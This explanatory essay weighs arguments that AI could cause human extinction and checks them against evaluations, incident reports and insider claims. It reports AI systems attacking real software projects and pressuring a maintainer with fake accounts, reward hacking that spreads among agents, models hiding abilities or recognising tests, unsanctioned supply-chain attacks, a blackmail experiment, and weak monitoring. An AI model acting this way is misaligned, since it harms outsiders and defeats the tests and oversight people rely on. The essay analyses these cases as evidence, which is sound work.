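LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave people that drive because their ancestors lived in social hierarchies, and a machine with a different history need not have it. LeCun adds that the cleverest people are not usually the ones in charge. He is right that intelligence does not bring a love of power, but instrumental convergence does not require one. As Carlsmith replies, power would help the machine with whatever goal it had. He compares this with human ambition. Most people never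 try to build a billion-dollar company, because the attempt would demand too much of them and probably fail, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

A more serious difficulty is that a system may never seek power, even if power would be useful to it. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages an electrical grid and, because of a faulty goal, sends electricity to only one of two towns during storms. The fault could do great harm without leading the system to hack other computers or resist repair. Training might discourage a system from seeking power, although Carlsmith suspects it would be hard to make one that understands how power would help it and consistently ignores this. Short-term goals would also reduce the danger, since a system with a goal for the next hour gains little from a plan that takes a year.

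Even a system that sought power might not get it. Carlsmith stresses that "better than human" does not mean able to do anything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which anyone can predict will beat a human player even though nobody can predict its moves. They think AI would have similar advantages outside chess, since it could copy itself almost instantly, work without rest, and pay or blackmail people to act for it. But chess players start with equal pieces and can see the whole board, whereas an AI in the real world might start with little money and few machines, need experiments that take months, and face defenders who have AI of their own.

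A layperson can assess the argument for instrumental convergence, which uses everyday reasoning. Specialists in computer security are needed to judge how likely a system would be to defeat the defences of its time, and they would have to guess at technology that does not exist yet.

### Premise 5: people could not correct this in time

Most technologies become safe because people learn from their failures. LeCun's comparison of AI with aircraft can support either side, because TIME's editors noted beside it that thousands of passengers died before aviation became as safe as it is now. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not make superintelligence safe this way, since the first serious failure would kill everyone who might have learned from it.

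Testing might not help either. A system that could pursue its goal better after its release would have a reason to behave well during testing. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* predicts that a superintelligent system would hide its abilities until it could win.

People might also use a system they knew to be dangerous. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans. They work for food and entertainment, but would take power if they had a good opportunity. At first their keepers confine them to a laboratory. Then a pandemic begins, and the chimpanzees can design a vaccine. Other chimpanzees could help a country win a war or a company beat its rivals. Each use would be hard to refuse and would give the chimpanzees more influence outside the laboratory.

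The main objection is that weaker systems will fail first. They will lie clumsily or break into computers and get caught, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, and people will respond while they still can. Societies have restrained other technologies. Many countries avoid human cloning, and accidents led the United States to reduce its use of nuclear power. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could well be enough.

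He also gives reasons why they might fail. Developers who penalise a system for the lies they detect may teach it to tell only lies that they cannot detect. Even a clear warning may not lead to enough action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about it in the 1980s, but climate change is still getting worse.

A layperson can judge more of this premise than of any other so far, because much of it concerns how companies and governments behave under pressure, which history and politics can help us judge. The technical question is whether AI will progress gradually enough for lessons from weaker systems to apply to stronger ones. If it does, the claim that people will have only one try is much weaker.

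### Premise 6: the result would be permanent

Human extinction would be permanent, but an AI takeover that people survived would not necessarily be. The usual reason for thinking it would last is that AI systems in control of armies, factories and communications could block any attempt to replace them and, unlike human dictators, would not grow old.

An AI would not need to hate people to harm them. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few humans wish orangutans ill, yet humans destroy the forests where orangutans live to get the land.

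Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is right and act on it, as some philosophers hope. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a truly general intelligence could examine its own goals and would seek ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues answer that intelligent people have often threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals in this way.

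Specialists have no special authority on whether a comfortable life under machine control would count as a catastrophe, because that is a question of values. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but he objects to people losing control by accident, before they understand what they are giving up.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind all six premises. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but nobody treats as "a separate species". They offer this comparison as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology.

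Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. A model may pass a medical exam long before a hospital can rely on it, because the hospital has to test the product, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. In fields where errors are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on the money, machinery and permissions that people give it. People can control these with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect much human work to gradually become supervising AI. If they are right, premises 4 and 5 fail, because people would decide how much power to hand over and would have decades to notice mistakes.

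But adoption can be fast. LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech-recognition system was using neural networks within eighteen months of the first papers showing that they helped. Slow adoption also gives no protection in two important cases. An AI company can use its newest system for its own research without waiting for hospitals or banks, and an agent that escapes onto the internet does not need anyone to adopt it.

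One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it does not make the essay false. Much of what the essay predicts concerns how quickly AI will spread through ordinary institutions, which a layperson can check. It is harder to know whether controls that work on present systems would work on much more capable ones.

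### The complaint about present harms

Some critics object to discussing existential risk because it takes attention from harms AI already causes. Self-driving cars have killed pedestrians, and people have used AI-generated images to spread inflammatory falsehoods. Politicians and charities have limited time and money, so addressing a distant danger may leave less for present ones. It may also suit an AI company to discuss a future superintelligence instead of the faults in its current products. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun calls extinction fears "extremely destructive" and says they have left a small proportion of high-school students depressed.

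This complaint is about priorities, and it does not show that any of the six premises is false. Whether a warning is true does not depend on its timing or its effects. Efforts to reduce the two kinds of harm do not always compete, since a law that makes companies test their systems and report accidents could reduce both. Anyone who makes the complaint should be able to name the measures that fear of extinction has displaced. A layperson can then check the claim against budgets and laws without knowing anything about machine learning.

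### Deliberate misuse

Two other routes to catastrophe do not involve a machine turning against its makers, so they would remain possible even if premise 3 were false.

AI could also threaten humanity through deliberate misuse. A terrorist group might use it to design a disease and plan its release. Aligning the system better with its users would not prevent this, and could make it more reliable at helping the group. This argument needs different premises: that AI gives people a destructive ability they would otherwise lack, that someone will use it, and that defences will fail so badly that humanity never recovers.

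The last of these is the hardest to establish. To make a weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Defenders can also use AI to find outbreaks and develop vaccines. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences often lie outside the AI system. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud later. Under the same approach, companies that sell synthetic DNA would screen their orders. A layperson can follow this reasoning, but needs biologists to say how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities.

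Misuse could also lead to a worldwide and permanent tyranny. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. A ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would have less reason to fear a mutiny, and could watch every citizen at little cost.

### Gradual loss of influence

The other route is a slow loss of human influence. Bales and colleagues note that people might voluntarily hand power to AI because it does useful work, as when an army lets it control drones. Each decision can be sensible on its own. A bank that approves loans by machine is cheaper to run than one that employs people to check each application, so its competitors copy it. Officials begin to rely on AI advice they have no time to examine. After some years, people still hold the offices and sign the documents, but they understand few of the decisions and could not run the services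 themselves.

Ordinary people could also lose influence even if machines always followed their instructions. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did the work, produced most of the wealth and fought the wars, a strike would achieve little and a government could more easily ignore its voters.

LeCun expects the opposite. He compares scientists who use AI to a professor with excellent students, who may be cleverer than the professor but still work on what the professor chooses. "We will still be their boss," he says. That is plausible as long as the boss can judge the work and do without the staff if necessary, because a boss who can do neither has little control.

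The weak point of this argument is also its claim that the loss would be permanent. While the systems obey, a parliament could still order a bank or an army to replace them with people, however expensive that would be. Gradual loss of influence becomes an existential catastrophe only if people can no longer reverse it, and nobody has shown when that would happen. An educated layperson is well placed to judge this argument because it depends on how institutions behave when they no longer need the people they serve.

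## Checking the argument against public evidence

Several premises of the argument concern things that AI systems already do to some degree, so a reader can check those premises against published evidence, even though nobody can test by experiment whether AI will end humanity.

### What anyone can read

The most common evidence is the published evaluation, in which researchers give an AI system tasks and report what it did. An evaluation can show that a system is capable of a task, or that it sometimes misbehaves under certain conditions. It is weaker evidence of what the system will do elsewhere, because the tasks may differ from real work and the system may detect that it is being tested.

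A system card, the safety report that a company issues with a new model, can contain figures that no outsider could collect. For example, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in its card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.5. But the company decides what goes into the card. Outside reviewers sometimes see more, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, did when it studied Anthropic's research and when it reviewed the company's risk report. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic removed some of the key findings from the public version of the research study.

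Government test reports come from bodies that have no AI product to sell, although they need the companies' cooperation to test a model before its release. Incident reports describe events outside a simulation, so they are harder to dismiss. But they cover only the incidents that somebody noticed, and they rarely record how many times nothing went wrong.

In the International AI Safety Report, a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews existing research. A reader who uses the report doesn't have to rely on one striking study, but it goes out of date quickly. The second edition appeared in February 2026, before the mathematical results and the security incident described below.

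### What AI systems can do

The clearest public evidence for the first premise, that people will build AI far more capable than themselves, comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a year. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems.

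This evidence is unusually good for a non-expert because it does not depend on trusting OpenAI. About 45% of the company's papers came with code that lets a computer check every step of the proof, according to the Xena Project. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof is either right or wrong and finding one does not require a factory, a budget or anyone's permission. OpenAI had also given the model about 4,000 problems and published no progress on roughly nine in ten of them. The results show that AI can outdo the best people at one demanding kind of thinking. That is enough for Carlsmith's version of the premise if that kind of thinking brings power. The results don't show what goals an AI system has.

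A second piece of evidence concerns speed. The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text. Developers measure its success on text it has not seen before:

loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%. A seemingly small difference of 10 percentage points separates a fluent chatbot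 from a system that solves problems mathematicians could not.

METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Its *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) notes that standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the computing power and data used to train it, would suggest a slowdown.

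The sevenfold figure does not mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times faster. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, because most of the progress since then came from later stages of training. The earlier part of the curve was therefore flat while abilities were growing fast, which makes the recent fall look more dramatic. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

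OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, so the figures also don't show that Hawking's self-improving machine has arrived. But OpenAI says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models, so self-improvement is no longer purely hypothetical.

### From ability to finished work

A high test score can exaggerate how useful a system is. METR estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The tasks were also self-contained and easy to mark. METR's *Notes* (2026) reports that the people in charge of the software would have rejected roughly half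 of the code it examined that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard automatic test.

Data from inside companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents could complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures are far below what influential forecasts imply and that the gap is widening. He may be right about those forecasts, but OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months.

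Productivity gains shrink further before they reach a company's customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Even when AI speeds up coding, people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users.

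Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, and it supports their view that society will have time to adapt to AI in most industries. It is less reassuring about an agent that escapes onto the internet, because such an agent would not depend on customers adopting it.

### An attack on a real software project

The other premises concern behaviour, and the best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. In July 2026 it was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, in 10 of which an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

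In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by the intended methods and mistook an unrelated software project for part of the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to the project. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to pressure them. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when its time ran out. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

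The test conditions were very different from everyday use. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off safety filters, and had not told them to avoid the internet. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had also set up the task wrongly, leaving it with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme attempts. Even so, a trustworthy agent would have reported that it could not finish the task.

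One possible excuse for Mythos 5's attack is that it thought everyone it met was part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They summarised the earlier part of the run, added statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

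Infobae reports that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs without a warning and 13% of runs with one inserted beforehand. Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added explicit evidence that the developers were real.

These results are most relevant to the third premise, that makers cannot reliably set an AI system's goals. Mythos 5 could tell right from wrong when asked, but it did not reliably act on that judgment in the middle of a long task. The case is weaker evidence for the fourth premise, about power. The model deceived a person because doing so might help it finish its task, which fits the idea of instrumental convergence. But Anthropic found that it pursued only the assigned task and no goal of its own.

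The incident is mildly encouraging on the fifth premise, whether people can correct such systems in time. An alert maintainer defeated the attack. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the problem within about an hour, although by then the agents had been active for up to three days. Critics of the argument expect people to learn from early, clumsy failures like this one.

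### Whether newer models behave better

In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. That may reflect better training, but the researchers think it may also reflect suspicion, because Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment. More generally, METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from tests of ability, often because the setting looks fake.

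This makes a passed test less informative. Suppose that a safe model would always pass a certain test, and that a dangerous one would pass 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9, so someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the model was dangerous should lower that to about 28%. A failed test is much more informative, because under these assumptions only a dangerous model can fail.

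The same problem affects the more reassuring government results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of any of four leading models sabotaging safety research. UK AISI acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the study's methods might not catch this.

Newer models are not always better behaved, either. Mythos 5.1 still attacked frequently in the replays. In separate simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets more often than the company's earlier models did, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The public evidence shows that behaviour varies greatly between models, with no steady trend yet.

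### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most tests cover one AI system at a time, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in all, that tested whether one agent's cheating leads others to cheat.

Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests. One test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A dishonest one could write code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

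Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record cheated anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

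The experiments are large, and Vaid fixed each one's design and predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. But their scope is narrow, because about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always last, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

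Cheating on a programming test is very different from seizing power, but the experiments matter to the argument because they expose a weakness in how people check AI systems. A company could test a model alone, find that it rarely cheats, and then deploy hundreds of copies in a setting where many of them cheat.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

Evidence on deliberate misuse is more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 randomly assigned participants used leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 used the internet alone.

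Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. These results fit the argument that making a weapon takes practical skill as well as instructions, and that chatbots are poor at teaching that skill.

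AI did seem to help a little. Its users had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each procedure. Combining the results from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI made success less likely) to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

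The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested beginners working alone, and a trained biologist might get much more help from the same models. The trial is good evidence that AI had not made virus production easy for novices by the summer of 2025. It doesn't show whether that is still true, and it has no bearing on whether AI systems might escape human control.

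### How to read one report

A reader can judge a report, or a news story about one, with five questions. UK AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra are a useful example because the result sounds alarming. Help Net Security covered them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack targets software that other people's systems depend on.

1. Who ran the test? UK AISI did, before the model's release. It does not sell AI, so it has less reason than OpenAI to play down a bad result.
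2. What did the testers allow? They switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the test measured what the model would attempt, which may be more than a customer could get it to do. Some testers go further and steer a model towards bad behaviour. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) describes a famous Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to blackmail a user. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options.
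3. How often did the behaviour occur, and compared with what? GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The words "despite being told not to" in the headline refer to something rarer. When the testers rewrote the instructions to limit the model to listed local targets, it still attacked outside ones, but only occasionally. A report that offers one shocking transcript and no rate deserves much less weight.
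4. Did harm follow? None could, because the testers simulated every target. The model may also have behaved differently if it noticed this, which UK AISI names as the main limitation of the results.
5. Which premise does it bear on? The attacks support the third premise, since OpenAI did not want a model that exceeds its instructions. The model often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. That is also relevant to the fifth premise, because asking a human is a safeguard only if a human answers. The test did not examine whether the model would try to keep power, or whether anyone could take it back.

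## Finding out what the speaker was in a position to know

Some of the people giving warnings have access to evidence that hasn't been published. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, describes the prediction of an overthrow that soon as an outlier. But OpenAI has models that the public has never used, and a reader may reasonably wonder whether Christiano based his warning on something the public hasn't seen.

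If he would have given the same warning whatever the results of OpenAI's secret tests, the warning is no evidence of those results. He may still have a good argument, but a listener can assess it the same way as anyone else's.

### Present systems, safeguards and future systems

An insider might know what a company's unreleased systems can do, how well its safety measures work, or what future systems will do. A single warning often includes claims about all three.

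Insiders clearly know more than outsiders about unreleased systems, and the length of that advantage is sometimes known. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. For about four months, only its staff and a limited set of partners knew from experience what the models could do. Unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast AI is improving. Including Anthropic's newest internal models raises the estimated pace to about 1.9 times the earlier rate, which contradicts the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the company's public models could defend that view.

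Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside, because a safeguard that has stopped working may leave no visible sign. Anthropic uses software filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this in August 2026 from Anthropic's own risk report, so any outsider who praised or mocked the filters before then would have been guessing.

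Even a company may not know what its own AI systems have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The company had looked for such cases in July but missed one from January, which staff found in August while gathering records for METR. An insider who sincerely said in the spring that nothing of the kind had happened would have been wrong.

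Insiders' judgments can also rest on little evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found this inadequate support for the conclusion. The employees had used the model far more than any outsider, so their opinions were worth having, but they were still only the opinions of 16 people who worked for the company that made it.

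Nobody has observed a future AI system, but an insider can see the next model in training, how much computing power the company has ordered and which way its internal measurements are moving. This information should help with forecasts for the next few months. It helps much less with the later premises of the argument, because company data can't settle whether governments would respond to a clear warning or whether people could ever reverse an AI takeover.

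Even forecasts for the next few months can be poor. METR's staff had not expected AI to be substantially speeding up research at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After 11 weeks at the company, four METR researchers estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI then published its own data, which showed only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, Mother Jones reports. Perhaps the two companies differ, or one of the measurements is misleading. Either way, someone who knew only one company from the inside could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the industry.

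Christiano's remark mixes these kinds of knowledge. He may well know how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are, and as a board member he has a better view of its safeguards than most people. But a forecast of a disaster by May also depends on what criminals attempt, how good everyone's defences are and how quickly people react, and he learns little about those from his position.

### What METR learned from withheld material

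Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers the risks from its own models, includes a chapter on whether a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The company rated that risk low, up from very low in February. It lists several limitations of the chapter, including that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or may notice more often than it believes when they are being tested.

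METR read the internal version of the chapter, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

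The withheld material mattered most for judging Anthropic's monitoring. The company uses automated systems to search records of what its models do inside the company and flag suspicious behaviour. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who reasoned correctly from the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

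Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the report and did not test the models or inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. We have some reason to believe the criticism because Anthropic allowed it to appear, although outsiders would not know about a review that a company had vetoed.

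The verdict also depends on how capable the models are, which will change. If the risk is low because they are not capable enough, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Two weeks later, METR returned to the same risk report with much more access, this time to examine the danger that AI might speed up AI research. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may already have passed an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself.

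People who have seen private evidence may still base their judgment partly on public facts. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR had seen non-public evidence, but it was confident partly because customers had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which anybody who followed the news could have known.

### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

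If inside information gave people much better knowledge of the future, an AI company's staff should make different predictions from everyone else. Anthropic compared its staff with the public in August 2026. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered similar questions. The best-known result in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) is that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

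The staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought an existing AI system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. They disagreed about the future, with nine in ten staff expecting AI to carry out such research on its own by 2027, compared with only 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of staff thought so for any task.

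TecnoAndroid argues from this that access alone cannot explain the gap. If staff were more confident because they had used better models, they should also have rated AI's current abilities more highly. That is a good point, but inside information could still explain part of the gap. Staff can also see how quickly each internal model improves on the last, and knowing the trend would affect their answers about 2030 more than those about today. The two groups may also agree about the present for different reasons, with staff answering from experience and some of the public from headlines.

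Experience of using AI probably explains part of the gap. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the survey's eight tasks, which ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Only 28% of those who had never used it agreed, compared with 96% of Anthropic's staff. That leaves a gap of 40 percentage points between staff and regular users, but staff also use AI more intensively. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查：大多数员工相信到 2030 年 AI 能完成至少八成工作*, a Chinese summary of Business Insider's coverage, mentions that they have bigger AI budgets and often try models before release.

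The kind of work people do seems to matter less than one might expect. Americans in computing, engineering and science thought AI would be able to do 33% of their work by 2030. Those who used AI regularly said 40%, compared with 75% among Anthropic's staff.

Selection could explain much of what is left. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and people who think it is a fad are more likely to leave, so the company could have an unusually high share of believers even if nobody learned anything there. Enthusiasm could add to this, because colleagues on an exciting project tend to reinforce one another's hopes. Staff also have a stake in the company, whose value depends on what people expect AI to do. All of this could be true even if the staff are honest and their views are correct.

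The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic could learn more by asking new employees on their first day and again a year later. If their forecasts rose sharply after they gained access, that would count against selection, although enthusiasm might still explain the change. For now, the 91% is good evidence of what people at one company believe, but only modest evidence of what AI will do. It doesn't represent AI researchers alone, since Anthropic's staff include lawyers, recruiters and salespeople. It also doesn't measure how dangerous they think AI is, since someone could expect AI to win a Nobel Prize and still consider it safe.

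### The certainty trough

People who work directly on a technology can be less certain about it than people who rely on their results. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this while studying the guidance systems of American nuclear missiles for his book *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how much guesswork went into them. For example, test missiles flew across the Pacific, but in a nuclear war missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where no one had tested them. Managers and officers who used the figures but hadn't produced them tended to trust them more. Critics further from the work, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were also sceptical.

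MacKenzie drew this as a curve of people's uncertainty against their distance from the research. Uncertainty is high among the researchers themselves, falls to its lowest among people one step removed, and rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole programme. He called the dip the *certainty trough*.

METR's study of Anthropic fits the left-hand side of the curve. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the findings, reports that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". Many commentators who had read only the published parts sounded much surer.

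For AI, the people one step removed would include investors, executives who no longer do research, and journalists who rely on a few sources inside a company. A listener might therefore be wary of someone who reports a laboratory's findings with more confidence than its researchers express. But the listener can't tell from this pattern whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk, because researchers who are unsure how dangerous a system is may be underestimating or exaggerating the danger.

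MacKenzie intended the curve as a rough sketch, and it has plenty of exceptions. LeCun was running AI research at Meta when he called the existential risk "preposterous", and Yudkowsky, who has never worked at a leading AI company, is as certain as anyone in the debate. The curve also does not fit every field. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), found that some scientists who built climate models had more trouble seeing the models' weaknesses than colleagues who worked with weather observations. People can become attached to what they have made, which is a reason to ask how a speaker reached a conclusion as well as how close they were to the work.

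### What Hawking could have known

Hawking was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge. The AI he knew best was his own typing software, which was no guide to superintelligence. He had no known access to AI laboratories' unpublished work and never claimed any, so his warnings are not evidence of what laboratories had secretly built by 2014 or 2017.

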